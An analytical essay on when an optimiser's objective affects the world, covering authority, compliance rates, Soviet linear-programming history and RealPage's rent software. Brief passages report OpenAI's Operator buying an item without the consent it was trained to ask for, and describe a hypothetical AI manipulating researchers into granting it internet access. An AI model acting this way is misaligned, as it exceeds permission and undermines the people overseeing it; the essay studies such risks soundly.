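# How much real-world action an AI needs for its objective to matter

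## From an objective in a model to an outcome in the world

Optimisation is the search through a set of options for the one that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Airlines use it to match crews to flights, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to train neural networks. The search runs inside a computer, on a description of the flights or on training data. What then happens at the airport depends on other things, such as whether the dispatcher uses the resulting roster and whether enough aircraft are fit to fly.

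Writing on AI risk often concerns systems that pursue an objective extremely well. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips. A program that only computes the best way to make paperclips changes nothing outside the computer. Its objective can matter only if people follow its advice or it has a machine to control, money to spend, staff, or wire. How much of this a system needs is largely a question of fact. Planners, landlords, engineers and shopkeepers have all worked with optimising systems, with widely differing results.

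### Searching and acting

An *objective* is the quantity that someone has set a system to maximise or minimise. For the route planner on a driver's phone, it might be the number of minutes to the destination. A *model* is the description the system uses for its calculations, such as the route planner's map with a speed for each road. If the planner compares two hundred routes the evening before a trip and picks the quickest, it is doing *offline optimisation*, which means searching for the best value of an objective inside a model or a fixed dataset, without acting in the world.

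In the essay *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski separates two activities that people call optimisation. In selection, an algorithm repeatedly builds a candidate solution and receives a score for it, and only the final answer counts. In control, a system with sensors and actuators, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every correction along the way counts. A chess program combines the two, since it searches through many moves internally and then plays one on the board. Demski considered equating selection with offline optimisation and control with online optimisation, but found the match close but imperfect, because natural selection tries out its candidates in the real world.

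A search inside a model is limited by the model's accuracy. A commenter on Demski's essay added that a system whose model doesn't match its surroundings may keep searching without optimising anything outside itself. For example, a route planner with an old map might choose a route over a bridge that has since closed. A better map would fix this, but the planner still couldn't affect the drive if the driver had left the phone at home.

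*Means of action* are whatever lets a system's output change something outside it, such as a message, a price, an order, a payment or a valve setting. The route planner has a voice and a screen, and a self-driving car also has steering and brakes. AI agents are language models equipped with software tools, so one can count their means of action. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools built to the Model Context Protocol, the prevailing standard for connecting language models to other software. He sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which edit files, send emails or steer drones. Action tools rose from 27% of all downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Packages that could execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These figures measure the supply of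 tools rather than their use, because Stein could see downloads but not whether an agent ever called a tool. He also counted each installation of a package as one use of every tool in it.

*Authority* is the power to have an output take effect without anyone else's approval. A clerk who prepares payments for a manager to sign has a means of action but no authority. If the clerk gets the manager's password, the clerk has authority, regardless of the office rules. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control for the research organisation Apollo Research, draw a related distinction between what an AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. A system may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or it may have permission to post but no access to the site.

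An AI agent can have the authority to act in practice without having permission. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator made a purchase, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent first. How much a system can do without asking therefore depends largely on how people set it up. Stein points out that voice assistants such as Siri ask the user at most steps, while a user can configure a coding agent to go through many steps from a single prompt.

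For a system that gives advice, the relevant measure is the *compliance rate*, the share of its recommendations that people carry out when they are free to refuse. A driver who takes eight of ten suggested turns has a compliance rate of 80%. An *override* is a human decision that replaces the system's output, as when a passenger in a self-driving car presses the stop button. Overrides matter most where the system acts unless someone intervenes, because its action then goes ahead if nobody is paying attention. A low override rate is therefore hard to interpret, because people may approve of what the system does or may not be watching. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied millions of exchanges between people and agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that,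 as tasks grew more complex, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

A *binding input* is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of any other input does not increase it. A baker with enough flour for ten cakes but enough eggs for only four can bake only four cakes, even with more flour.

Finally, in a *closed loop*, the system's actions take effect, something measures the results, and the measurements guide the next actions. A thermostat switches the boiler on, senses the temperature, and switches the boiler off when the room is warm enough. This takes very little intelligence. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to have some representation of how actions lead to outcomes and to adapt when that relation changes, so a thermostat does not qualify. The thermostat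 can still keep a room at 20 degrees, which even an excellent heating model cannot do on a laptop that isn't connected to the boiler.

### Swapping the objective

Whether an objective matters comes down to one comparison. Keep the system and its means of action as they are, give it a different objective, and see whether the world turns out differently. Write J for the original objective, J′ for the replacement, and Y for some outcome outside the system, such as the rent on a flat or the electricity that a building uses. The effect of the objective is then

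E[Y | system optimises J] − E[Y | system optimises J′]

where E is the expected value, an average over everything that chance may alter, and the upright bar means "given that". If nobody acts on the output, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero, however good the optimiser.

Comparing the system with no system, though simpler, would include effects that have nothing to do with the objective. A firm that installs planning software first has to count its stock and write down its rules, which may raise output whatever the software maximises. The swap test excludes such gains. The closest concept in the literature is performative power, which measures how far a firm can change people's behaviour or circumstances by changing its algorithm.

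A difference of zero is informative only if J and the replacement objective J′ would lead to different actions. On a road without turnings, for example, the quickest route is also the shortest, so replacing minutes with kilometres changes nothing, even in a car that drives itself. People may also respond to the swap. Drivers who trust a planner that finds quick routes will soon ignore one that finds slow routes. The test holds their freedom to refuse constant but lets them refuse as often as they like, so their refusals are part of the result.

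Hardly anyone runs this experiment in full. The evidence usually comes from approximations, such as comparing the months before and after an installation, or comparing people who took the advice with people who did not. Other things may also have changed over those months, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

It often helps to break the effect into parts:

effect = decisions made × share carried out × effect of each

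Suppose a route planner makes a million suggestions a day, drivers follow half of them, and each one followed saves ten seconds. Together they save about 1,400 hours a day. The saving has to be measured against what the driver would otherwise have done. A driver who would have taken the recommended road anyway raises the compliance rate but adds nothing to the saving. Multiplying these numbers is a bookkeeping device rather than a law, and it breaks down in some cases.

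### A workshop with a plan

A workshop makes paperclips and packs them in boxes. A box takes 1 kg of wire and half an hour of labour. For the week the workshop has 100 kg of wire and 40 hours of labour, and through poor scheduling it makes 60 boxes. Sixty boxes need only 30 hours, so the staff spend the other ten waiting for machines or instructions. A planning program receives the figures for wire and labour, with the number of boxes as its objective. If x is that number, the program looks for the largest x for which

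x ≤ 100 (wire) and 0.5x ≤ 40 (labour).

The answer is 80, and labour is the binding input. The workshop's actual output depends on what people do with the plan and on what the program is allowed to do by itself.

| Arrangement | Boxes in the week |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads the plan | 60 |
| The foreman follows it half the time | 70 |
| The foreman always follows it | 80 |
| Always followed, and the program may buy wire | 80 |
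| Always followed, and the program may hire 20 more hours | 100 |
| Always followed, and the program may do both | 120 |

The first three rows use the same calculation and differ only in what the foreman does. Letting the program buy wire adds no boxes, because 20 kg is already left over at the end of a perfect week. Letting it hire adds 20 boxes, all from the first ten extra hours. The wire runs out at 100 boxes, so the last ten hours produce nothing unless the program can also order another 20 kg.

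The formula works for the half-obedient foreman if every change has the same effect. Suppose the plan makes 20 changes to the old schedule, each of which recovers half an hour, enough for one more box. Half of those changes then yield 20 × 0.5 × 1 = 10 extra boxes. If instead ten of the changes recover 45 minutes each and the other ten only 15, a foreman who makes only the more valuable ten gains 15 boxes, while one who makes only the other ten, perhaps because they are easier, gains five. The compliance rate and average effect are the same in both cases. The formula therefore gives the wrong total whenever people choose which advice to follow by how much it is worth or how much trouble it is. It also fails when effects depend on one another. For example, the right to buy wire adds no boxes by itself but adds 20 once the program can also hire.

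If the objective is instead J′, the amount of wire left over on Friday, the best plan is to make no boxes. If nobody reads the plan, output is 60 under either objective, so the difference is zero. If the program's schedule takes effect without anyone's approval, output is 80 under J and zero under J′, a difference of 80. A foreman who is free to refuse would follow the plan for 80 boxes but reject the plan for none, leaving output at 60 and the difference at 20. With the same planning skill, changing the program's objective therefore changes output four times as much when the program has authority as when a foreman can refuse. The whole increase comes from carrying out a plan that a sensible person would have rejected.

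The example so far has assumed that the program's figures are right. If a box actually takes 36 minutes, the workshop can finish only 66 in 40 hours, and a program that receives no reports will plan for 80 again the next week. In a closed loop, the program gets the count of finished boxes each evening and can correct its estimate. With authority to hire, it could then hire eight more hours of labor and reach 80. Without that authority, it would at least produce a plan that the staff could carry out.

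### Efficacy and affordances

Two scales from the literature address parts of this question. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use the word *efficacy* for an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They rate efficacy from E.0 to E.5, based on the agent's impact and the type of environment. Impact ranges from observation alone, through minor (or "constrained") and intermediate impact, to comprehensive impact, which approaches full control. The environment may be simulated, with contained and often resettable states; mediated, where the agent affects the world only through people; or physical, where it moves tangible objects without human help. An agent that can only observe rates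 E.0 in any environment. Constrained impact in a simulation rates E.1, and the level rises by one for each step up in impact and by one for each step from a simulated to a mediated to a physical environment, reaching E.5 for comprehensive impact in a physical environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, at E.1 because it acts only on a simulated board and cannot change the rules. They place ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide but cannot act online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is at E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car is at E.4. The ranking depends little on skill, as AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but ranks below a chatbot that made frequent mistakes.

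Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as a heuristic for rating what a system might do, before anyone has seen what it does. It gives complete control of a simulation the same rating, E.3, as constrained action in the physical world, although by the swap test a sealed simulation makes no difference to the world outside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring impact by "empowerment", a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent can influence what it will later sense, but an agent in a sealed simulation could score highly on that too. For mediated environments, the scale does not separately record how often people comply, so an adviser whom one client in twenty obeys may receive the same level as one whom nearly all obey. A bank transfer made by software fits none of the three environments well, since it is real, needs no human intermediary and moves no tangible object. Kasirzadeh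 and Gabriel say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. Including reversibility would change the assessment of current agents, because most of the actions in Anthropic's study were low-risk and reversible, as Digital Watch reported.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact account of what a system can do in a given place. It defines a system's available *affordances* as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. Affordances are close to means of action, but they include resources as well as outlets. The paper distinguishes three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities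 also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain from its current position. Conversation is an absolute capability of a chatbot saved in cold storage, but it is neither a contextual nor a reachable capability until someone loads the chatbot. For a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, such addition is a reachable capability, because the model can find a calculator there.

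While developers train a language model offline, on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow enormously, but most of its outputs affect nothing in the world and its contextual capabilities stay about the same. Affordances grow when more people use the system, when developers connect it to actuators or software, and when training moves online, where the system learns by interacting with an environment. They shrink under guardrails, such as a rule that the system must ask a person before it spends money or runs code.

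A list of affordances doesn't show how much each one affects output. In the workshop, an account with a wire merchant is an affordance, but it adds no boxes as long as labour is the limiting constraint. A screen in the foreman's office is also an affordance, and output is 60, 70 or 80 boxes depending on how often he acts on what he reads there. The system itself could also influence such behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system whose only outlet is a terminal for exchanging messages with researchers, and suggest that it might manipulate them into granting it access to the internet. A planner of that kind in the workshop might talk the foreman into the schedule that produces nothing, and his freedom to refuse would then no longer limit the difference to 20 boxes.

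## Soviet optimal planning: good plans without authority over inputs

In the late 1930s, engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust took a scheduling problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematics professor in Leningrad. Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990) dates the request to 1937, while Boldyrev and Düppe's *Programming the USSR*, a study based on archives and interviews, dates it to 1938. The trust had eight machines for peeling five kinds of wood. Each machine peeled each kind at a different speed, and the trust needed the five kinds in fixed proportions. The engineers wanted to know how to divide the machines' time to get the most peeled wood.

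Gardner gives a small version of the problem with two machines and two kinds of wood, A and B, which the plant needs in equal amounts. In a day the first machine can peel 10 units of either kind, and the second can peel 20 units of A or 40 of B. If both machines divide their day in the same way, they produce at most 18.75 units of each kind. The best plan keeps the first machine on A all day and has the second spend half the day on each kind, which yields 20 units of each. If the first machine peels only B, they produce at most 16.7 units of each.

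*Linear programming* is the general method for such problems, in which output and the use of inputs rise in proportion. In one line, the task is to

maximise v·y subject to Cy ≤ x and y ≥ 0

where y is the list of amounts to produce, v is the value of one unit of each product, x is the amount of each input on hand, and C is a table of how much of each input a unit of each product uses up. The product v·y is the total value of the output. The plywood engineers had no values to put in v. They had fixed proportions instead, so Kantorovich maximised the number of complete sets.

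### What one more unit is worth

Kantorovich solved these problems by giving each kind of wood a trial price and correcting it. In Gardner's example, the trial prices are 5 for A and 3 for B. At those prices, a day on the second machine is worth 100 if it peels A and 120 if it peels B, so the machine is assigned to B and the plant runs short of A. If the price of A is raised to 6, the day is worth 120 either way. The machine can then split its time between the two kinds, which gives the best plan. The trust's problem took seven rounds of correction. Gardner doesn't regard the procedure as a complete algorithm, because with many products it was unclear which price to change, and the corrections might repeat without reaching a solution. The American mathematician George Dantzig later devised the simplex algorithm, which solves any linear programme in a finite number of steps.

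Inputs have prices of this kind too. An input's *shadow price* is how much one more unit would add to the objective if the plan were adjusted to make the best use of it. In the example, an extra day on the first machine would add about 6.7 units of each wood, and an extra day on the second would add about 13.3. In the paperclip workshop, an extra hour of labour would add two boxes until the wire runs short at 50 hours, and extra wire would add nothing before that point.

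Kantorovich first called these numbers "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations". Gardner attributes the change to politics. "Objectively" was meant to deflect the accusation that Kantorovich held a subjective theory of value, and "valuations" distinguished the numbers from value in Marx's sense.

A shadow price shows a factory director which input to ask for, but he still has to get it from whoever allocates it. Official prices can also undo a good plan. Suppose the state sets the same price for A and B and judges the director by the value of his output. He will keep the second machine on B all day. The factory then has at most 10 units of A to go with 40 of B, which makes 10 matched pairs instead of 20.

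### Factories, ministries and Gosplan

The State Planning Committee, Gosplan, drew up the national plan, and other state bodies fixed prices and allocated supplies, while Kantorovich could only write to them. According to Boldyrev and Düppe, he saw that optimisation inside a factory could succeed only if national planning followed the same logic. In 1942 he finished a long exposition of his method, and a colleague passed it to Gosplan. At a meeting there in 1943, the statistician Boris Yastremskii objected that "the fascist Pareto" also talked about an optimum, a dangerous comparison at the time. The following year Vladimir Starovsky, who headed Gosplan's statistical agency, ruled out any practical use of the proposals at Gosplan, and Kantorovich turned away from national economic policy.

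His supporters tried again in 1954, after Stalin's death, in a letter promising that optimisation would raise national output by at least 50 to 70%, a figure nobody ever tested. Starovsky and another Gosplan economist replied that the valuations contradicted Marx's labour theory of value and that the method needed too much information and computing power. They accepted the method for transport and for cutting materials, provided that it stayed with provincial, local and industrial authorities, which meant Gosplan could agree without giving up any of its own decisions.

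The best-known story about cutting comes from the Egorov railway-car plant in Leningrad. Gardner takes it from an article by the Soviet émigré economist Aron Katsenelinboigen. The plant used Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. Steelworks in the region depended on that scrap and ran short, so the Leningrad party headquarters summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy. The military, which needed him for its atomic programme, rescued him. In a popular version from the news outlet NeMoskva (2026), the saving was 4% of the metal, and the plant nearly lost its bonus because it had missed its scrap target. The two versions differ on the size of the saving and who suffered from it, so the details are uncertain.

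If Gardner's version is right, the plant had enough authority to change how it cut metal, and the change had effects far outside the plant. Using less steel per carriage should have benefited everyone, but that also required someone to reduce the plant's steel allocation and revise the steelworks' plans, which neither Kantorovich nor the plant could do.

From the late 1950s the state supported the new methods generously. Kantorovich became deputy director of a laboratory in Novosibirsk, and a large institute for mathematical economics opened in Moscow in 1963. He received the Lenin Prize in 1965 and shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. Katsenelinboigen, who had helped to develop the methods, estimates in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986) that about 1,100 people gained higher degrees in the field. He thinks political leaders liked it because it seemed to offer a more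 efficient economy without reducing their power. Yet he finds no significant effect on the economy. When people built working models, he writes, the system "rejected them as if they were a foreign body". Under pressure from above, Gosplan set up a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s, but about ten years later it was reduced to part of another department.

Some uses lasted, mostly in transport and related problems according to Gardner, although Kantorovich also counted among his greatest successes that planners began to put a price on land, water and forests, which they had previously treated as free. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), Kantorovich adds the long-term planning of some branches of industry and the location of farm production. Boldyrev and Düppe describe an automated management system for the steel industry, commissioned by the state supply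 agency, but say it is unclear whether it mattered much for productivity. In the early 1980s Kantorovich complained that the number of industries making and using the calculations had halved from one five-year plan to the next.

The Nobel lecture also gives one reason good local plans were hard to sustain. Local bodies, Kantorovich said, were "evaluated not by the theoretical indices but by actual prices". If one region or branch adopted its own valuations, they would conflict with those of its neighbours. A manager who followed the optimal plan could therefore be rated lower than one who ignored it.

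### Planning a whole economy

Kantorovich hoped to apply the method to the entire country. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks whether this could have worked even if nobody had stood in the way. By one count, the Soviet economy of 1983 had 12 million distinct products. For a linear programme with n variables and m constraints, the best guarantee Shalizi could find puts the number of computing steps in proportion to

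(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error that the planners will accept. If the constraints multiply along with the products, the time needed grows as n^3.5.

In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. A thousand places make 12 billion variables. The computation then takes about 30 billion (1,000^3.5) times as long, so one second becomes roughly a thousand years.

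Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error, ε. Some Soviet reformers wanted to compute only the prices and let enterprises trade at them, but as far as anyone knows that is just as hard. Planners could split the economy into small problems and solve each separately, but the parts all draw on the same labour, and ignoring such links would produce something much like independent firms in a market. Linear programming also can't handle fixed costs, such as the crew that a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs whether it is full or empty, because it assumes that costs rise in proportion to output. No general method efficiently solves large problems that include such costs.

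The thousand-year estimate comes from a worst-case formula. Shalizi grants that economic problems might have a special structure that makes them easier, but he sees no good reason to expect it. He calculates that computers would have to double in speed about 35 times to make up for the thousand places.

Faster computers would not help with the data or the objective. People lie to planners about what they have and what they can make, and there is no good mathematical remedy for that. Someone must also choose v, which sets how many towels a nappy is worth, and the same for millions of other goods. Kantorovich avoided this by assuming a "given assortment", meaning fixed proportions like those for the plywood. But planners must then choose the proportions, and citizens will disagree about them.

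Some readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown central planning to be computable. Shalizi (2012) answers in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott's method starts from a list of desired outputs, with one fixed way of making each, and adds up the inputs required. For the Plywood Trust, this would show how much machine time a schedule needs, but not which machine should peel which wood. Shalizi also stresses that Kantorovich's kind of planning is entirely possible with good data, an unambiguous objective and a problem of limited scope, and that the limit on scope rises with computing power. The plywood problem met all three conditions.

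### Model, computation or authority

A plan can fail because its model is wrong, because nobody can compute it in time, or because the planners can't get it carried out. Computation was no obstacle in a single factory. By 1975, according to Kantorovich, computers could quickly solve problems with thousands of constraints and up to hundreds of thousands of variables. A detailed national plan was far larger and would have failed on this ground, but no one attempted one. Gosplan rejected the proposals in 1944, before it had a computer to try them on, and in 1954 its economists objected to the theory as well as citing computing power.

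The evidence of faulty models is stronger. Kantorovich told his Nobel audience that the necessary data often contained large errors or did not exist, because nobody had needed them before. Katsenelinboigen criticises the theory for assuming that enterprises would report their capacity truthfully and try to exceed their targets. A director who admitted to spare capacity could expect a higher target the next year. In the NeMoskva version of the scrap story, the plant saved 4% of its metal and was then ordered to save another 4%. A group under the control scientist A. Ya. Lerner tried to design incentives for honest reporting, but Lerner lost his job after he asked to emigrate, and the work went little further. The data were therefore bad partly because of how the authorities set targets, and a better mathematician could not have corrected them from outside.

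Lack of authority is the cause the record supports most directly. The same mathematics was used to cut metal and route freight, where the people in charge could change their own practice, but not to set national prices and targets, which only the central authorities could change. Gardner notes that Kantorovich showed very little interest in the institutions an optimal plan would need. Comparing the local and national cases does not isolate the effect of authority, because the national problem was also far larger and its data were worse. If Gosplan had handed its powers to Kantorovich in 1944, his orders would have reached every factory, but he would have had to base them on the factories' own reports and calculate them without a computer.

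## Rent-setting software: recommendations that landlords carry out

RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, sells programs that recommend rents to apartment landlords. Landlords are free to refuse, but they often charged what the programs recommended, and by 2023 they used them for about 4.2 million American apartments. Kantorovich, who also had no power to set prices, could work out what a Soviet factory's inputs were worth, but the authorities who set prices would not use his numbers. Software that runs one plant directly, as Google's came to do with data-centre cooling, needs nobody's agreement but changes only that plant.

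Much of the public information about the programs comes from the amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), in which the federal government and ten states sued RealPage and several large landlords. RealPage later settled with the federal government without admitting wrongdoing, so the complaint's account of the software remains an allegation. The complaint mainly concerns YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. A third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017, relied mostly on information about competitors that landlords typed in themselves.

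### From lease data to a daily rent

According to the complaint, every landlord using YieldStar or its successor agreed to share private data that RealPage updated each night. For each apartment, the data included the rent after discounts, the length and status of the lease, and features such as the layout. RealPage also received counts of visits and applications from prospective tenants. It added lease data from customers of its other products, which brought the total to more than 16 million apartments. It also used the results of over 50,000 phone calls a month to landlords.

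Three or four times a year, RealPage trained the newer program's models of supply and demand on millions of signed leases. The program then produced a fresh recommendation every night for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building, such as the one-bedrooms:

1. It picked out nearby buildings with similar apartments and rents, and used their leases to draw a range from a market minimum to a market maximum. It never recommended a rent below the minimum, but it could go above the maximum.
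2. It forecast vacancies and applications, and checked whether the building was signing leases as fast as expected.
3. If leasing ran ahead or behind, it recommended a new rent. If leasing was on track but competitors' rents had moved, it still recommended a change, to keep the building's position among them.
4. To choose the size of the change, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent.
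5. Once a manager had entered a rent for the floor plan, it worked out a price for each apartment, starting date and length of lease.

Suppose a building needs ten new leases this month and would get twelve at a rent of $1,500. If each extra $10 in rent loses half a lease, the program can recommend $1,540 and still fill ten apartments. If it loses only a quarter of a lease, the program can recommend $1,580. The recommended rent therefore depends heavily on the program's estimate of how sensitive renters are to price, which it made partly from competitors' private data.

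The program could also use competitors' data at the last step. If too many leases would end in the same month, it raised the price of leases ending that month, so that the landlord would not have to fill many apartments at once. RealPage strongly recommended a setting that made the program also take competitors' expiring leases into account. With that setting on, even a manager who rejected every recommendation would charge rents that depended partly on when competitors' leases expired.

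### Accepting, overriding and auto-accept

Each morning the building's manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. According to the complaint, the system made refusing harder than accepting. A manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to give a written reason for each one she turned down. RealPage wanted reasons based on information that was unavailable to its model, such as building work. The reasons went to a RealPage pricing adviser or, at some landlords, to an in-house employee whom RealPage had certified. If the adviser disagreed, the disagreement went to the manager's supervisor.

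*Auto-accept* was a setting that put recommendations into effect without the manager's approval if they stayed within certain limits, by default a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. A landlord could change the limits or switch the setting off. At a rent of $1,500, the recommended rise to $1,540 would go through automatically because it is less than 3%. A rise to $1,560 would not, unless the landlord had also switched on partial auto-accept, which would raise the rent to the daily limit of $1,545. Within a week, the rent could reach $1,620 before anyone had to look at it. Inside those limits, the program had authority in the sense defined earlier, although the landlord had granted that authority and could withdraw it.

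The Justice Department alleges that RealPage told its staff to have auto-accept turned on when new customers started, then build enough trust for them to widen its limits. If a landlord did not want auto-accept, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of zero. The setting would have no effect at first, but advisers would later only have to argue about the size of the limits.

The acceptance rate depends on the definition of acceptance. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that definition, the Justice Department puts the average rate at 40 to 50% for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a press report that gives a rate of 80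 to 90%.

None of these figures is quite a compliance rate. A 5% margin on a $1,500 rent is $75 either way, and many daily changes would be smaller than that, so a manager who ignored the program and kept yesterday's rent would often count as following it. The 1% margin can miss the program's influence. If the program recommends $1,550 and the manager goes from $1,500 to $1,530, she has been influenced, but her choice is a refusal under RealPage's definition. Even if she keeps yesterday's rent, it may have come from a recommendation she accepted the day before.

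### Better pricing or coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim, economists at the Wharton School and Boston College, matched landlords' decisions to adopt pricing software with yearly rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They collected the adoption decisions by hand from conference surveys, press releases and web searches. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. About 25% of the buildings, 34% of the apartments and all of the 20 largest management companies used pricing software, almost all of it from RealPage.

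The software could help each landlord adjust rents faster when demand changes, which Calder-Wang and Kim call responsive pricing. Or it could lead its users to charge the rents that are best for all of them together, as though they had coordinated. In a recession, a landlord who reacts quickly cuts the rent and fills more apartments, while landlords who coordinate keep rents higher and accept more empty ones.

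In 2009, during the recession, buildings with the software charged about 3.8% less than comparable buildings without it. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged about 2.7% more, and their occupancy was about 0.7 percentage points lower. These differences are strong evidence for responsive pricing. The pattern in rents remained when Calder-Wang and Kim predicted adoption from each company's exposure to the software in other cities, which should reduce bias from local conditions. The evidence that the software raised occupancy in 2009 is weaker, because their preferred estimate, a gain of 0.4 points, is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

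The recovery doesn't show whether users also coordinated, because quicker pricing and coordination both predict higher rents and more vacancies in a boom. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighbourhoods. Wider use should move users' rents and occupancy in the same direction if the software only makes landlords quicker to adjust rents, but should raise rents and lower occupancy if landlords coordinate. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and lower occupancy. Going from no use to full use of the same program in a census tract was associated with rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower for YieldStar, and rents about 7% higher and occupancy 5.6 points lower for LRO. The effects were weaker when they used zip codes, which are larger, especially for YieldStar. Costs might also have risen more in neighbourhoods with many users, which could produce the same pattern.

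To deal with costs, they estimated how renters choose between apartments in ten cities, including Atlanta, Los Angeles and Seattle. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3% of its tenants. If all the professionally managed buildings in their data do so together, they lose only about 1.3%, because fewer tenants have somewhere better to go. In the simplest model, the most profitable rent p satisfies

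(p − c) / p = 1 / ε

where c is the cost of letting one more apartment and ε is the percentage of tenants lost when the rent rises by 1%. A smaller ε therefore means a higher markup over cost. RealPage's customers could not expect the full benefit of acting together, since most buildings did not use its software.

Calder-Wang and Kim then asked what each owner appeared to be maximising. In their model, owner f chooses rents to maximise

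Π_f + τ × (the combined profits of other owners using the same software)

where Π_f is the owner's own profit. If τ is 0, each owner cares only about its own profit. If τ is 1, it counts every other user's profit as much as its own. Either value implies a certain markup for each apartment, and subtracting the markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. Under the right value of τ, the unexplained part of that cost should have nothing to do with how many similar apartments competitors offer, because those apartments affect the markup but not the cost of running the building.

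For the years before RealPage bought LRO, the test favoured the hypothesis that users of the same program maximised their joint profits over the hypothesis that each maximised its own. This result was statistically significant for both programs. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. For 2018 and 2019, it could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage's customers from competition, although it favoured partial coordination. That fits RealPage's statement that it kept the two programs' databases separate after the purchase.

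This is unusually close to the swap test, with individual profit and joint profit as the two objectives. But Calder-Wang and Kim made the comparison in a model of the rental market, not in an experiment. They also had no access to RealPage's algorithm. Its programmers might have written joint profit into it, or it might have recommended high rents by mistake because it underestimated how many tenants a building would lose. The study therefore cannot show that anyone agreed to fix prices.

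### Why the estimates differ

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019, joint pricing added an average of $24.9 a month to the rent of an apartment priced with the software, or about 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. RealPage's total effect on rents may have been larger, because this estimate covers only coordination. It leaves out the effect of faster pricing, which lowered rents in 2009 and raised them in later years, and any increases by landlords without the software who saw their competitors charge more. The estimates also vary widely, with a quarter above $36.8.

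In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of coordinated pricing in 2023 much higher, at an average of $70 a month for each apartment with the software, or $3.8 billion in total. Rents had risen since 2019, which accounts for some of the gap. The result also depends heavily on how many landlords are assumed to act together. Calder-Wang and Kim's main estimate treats users of YieldStar and LRO as two separate groups. If all of RealPage's customers had coordinated as one group, the estimate for 2019 would be $53.1, or about 3% of the rent.

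The yearly totals differ for the same reasons, and also because of an apparent error. Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion a year, but $24.9 a month on 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.25 billion.

RealPage called the allegations baseless and its products legally compliant in a statement quoted in Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. It also argues, Courthouse News reports, that the software makes recommendations in all directions, including cuts, and never advises landlords to keep empty apartments off the market. The rents of 2009 support the point about cuts, but they do not show whether landlords coordinated, because a group of landlords maximising their joint profit would also cut rents in a slump, only by less than competitors would.

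RealPage has also written that a building's own supply and demand affect its software's recommendations much more than a competitor's rents do. That statement doesn't specify how the software estimates demand. If it estimates how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone, it should recommend competitive rents, but if it estimates the smaller loss that follows when all of RealPage's customers raise their rents together, it will recommend higher ones.

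### Performative power

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but a rent forecast can affect the rent. If a program predicts that an apartment will let for $1,540, the manager may ask $1,540 and find a tenant, and the signed lease then becomes part of the data for later forecasts. *Performative prediction* is prediction that changes what it predicts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use the idea to measure how much influence a firm has through its algorithm. They define performative power as

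P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where U is the set of people or things the algorithm might affect and |U| is their number. F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. For each member u, z(u) is the data without a given change f, and z_f(u) is the data with it. The distance between them, dist, could be a number of dollars. The sum runs over every member of U, E is the expected value, and "sup" means the largest value that any available change could produce. Measuring the effect of one actual change therefore gives a lower bound on the firm's power.

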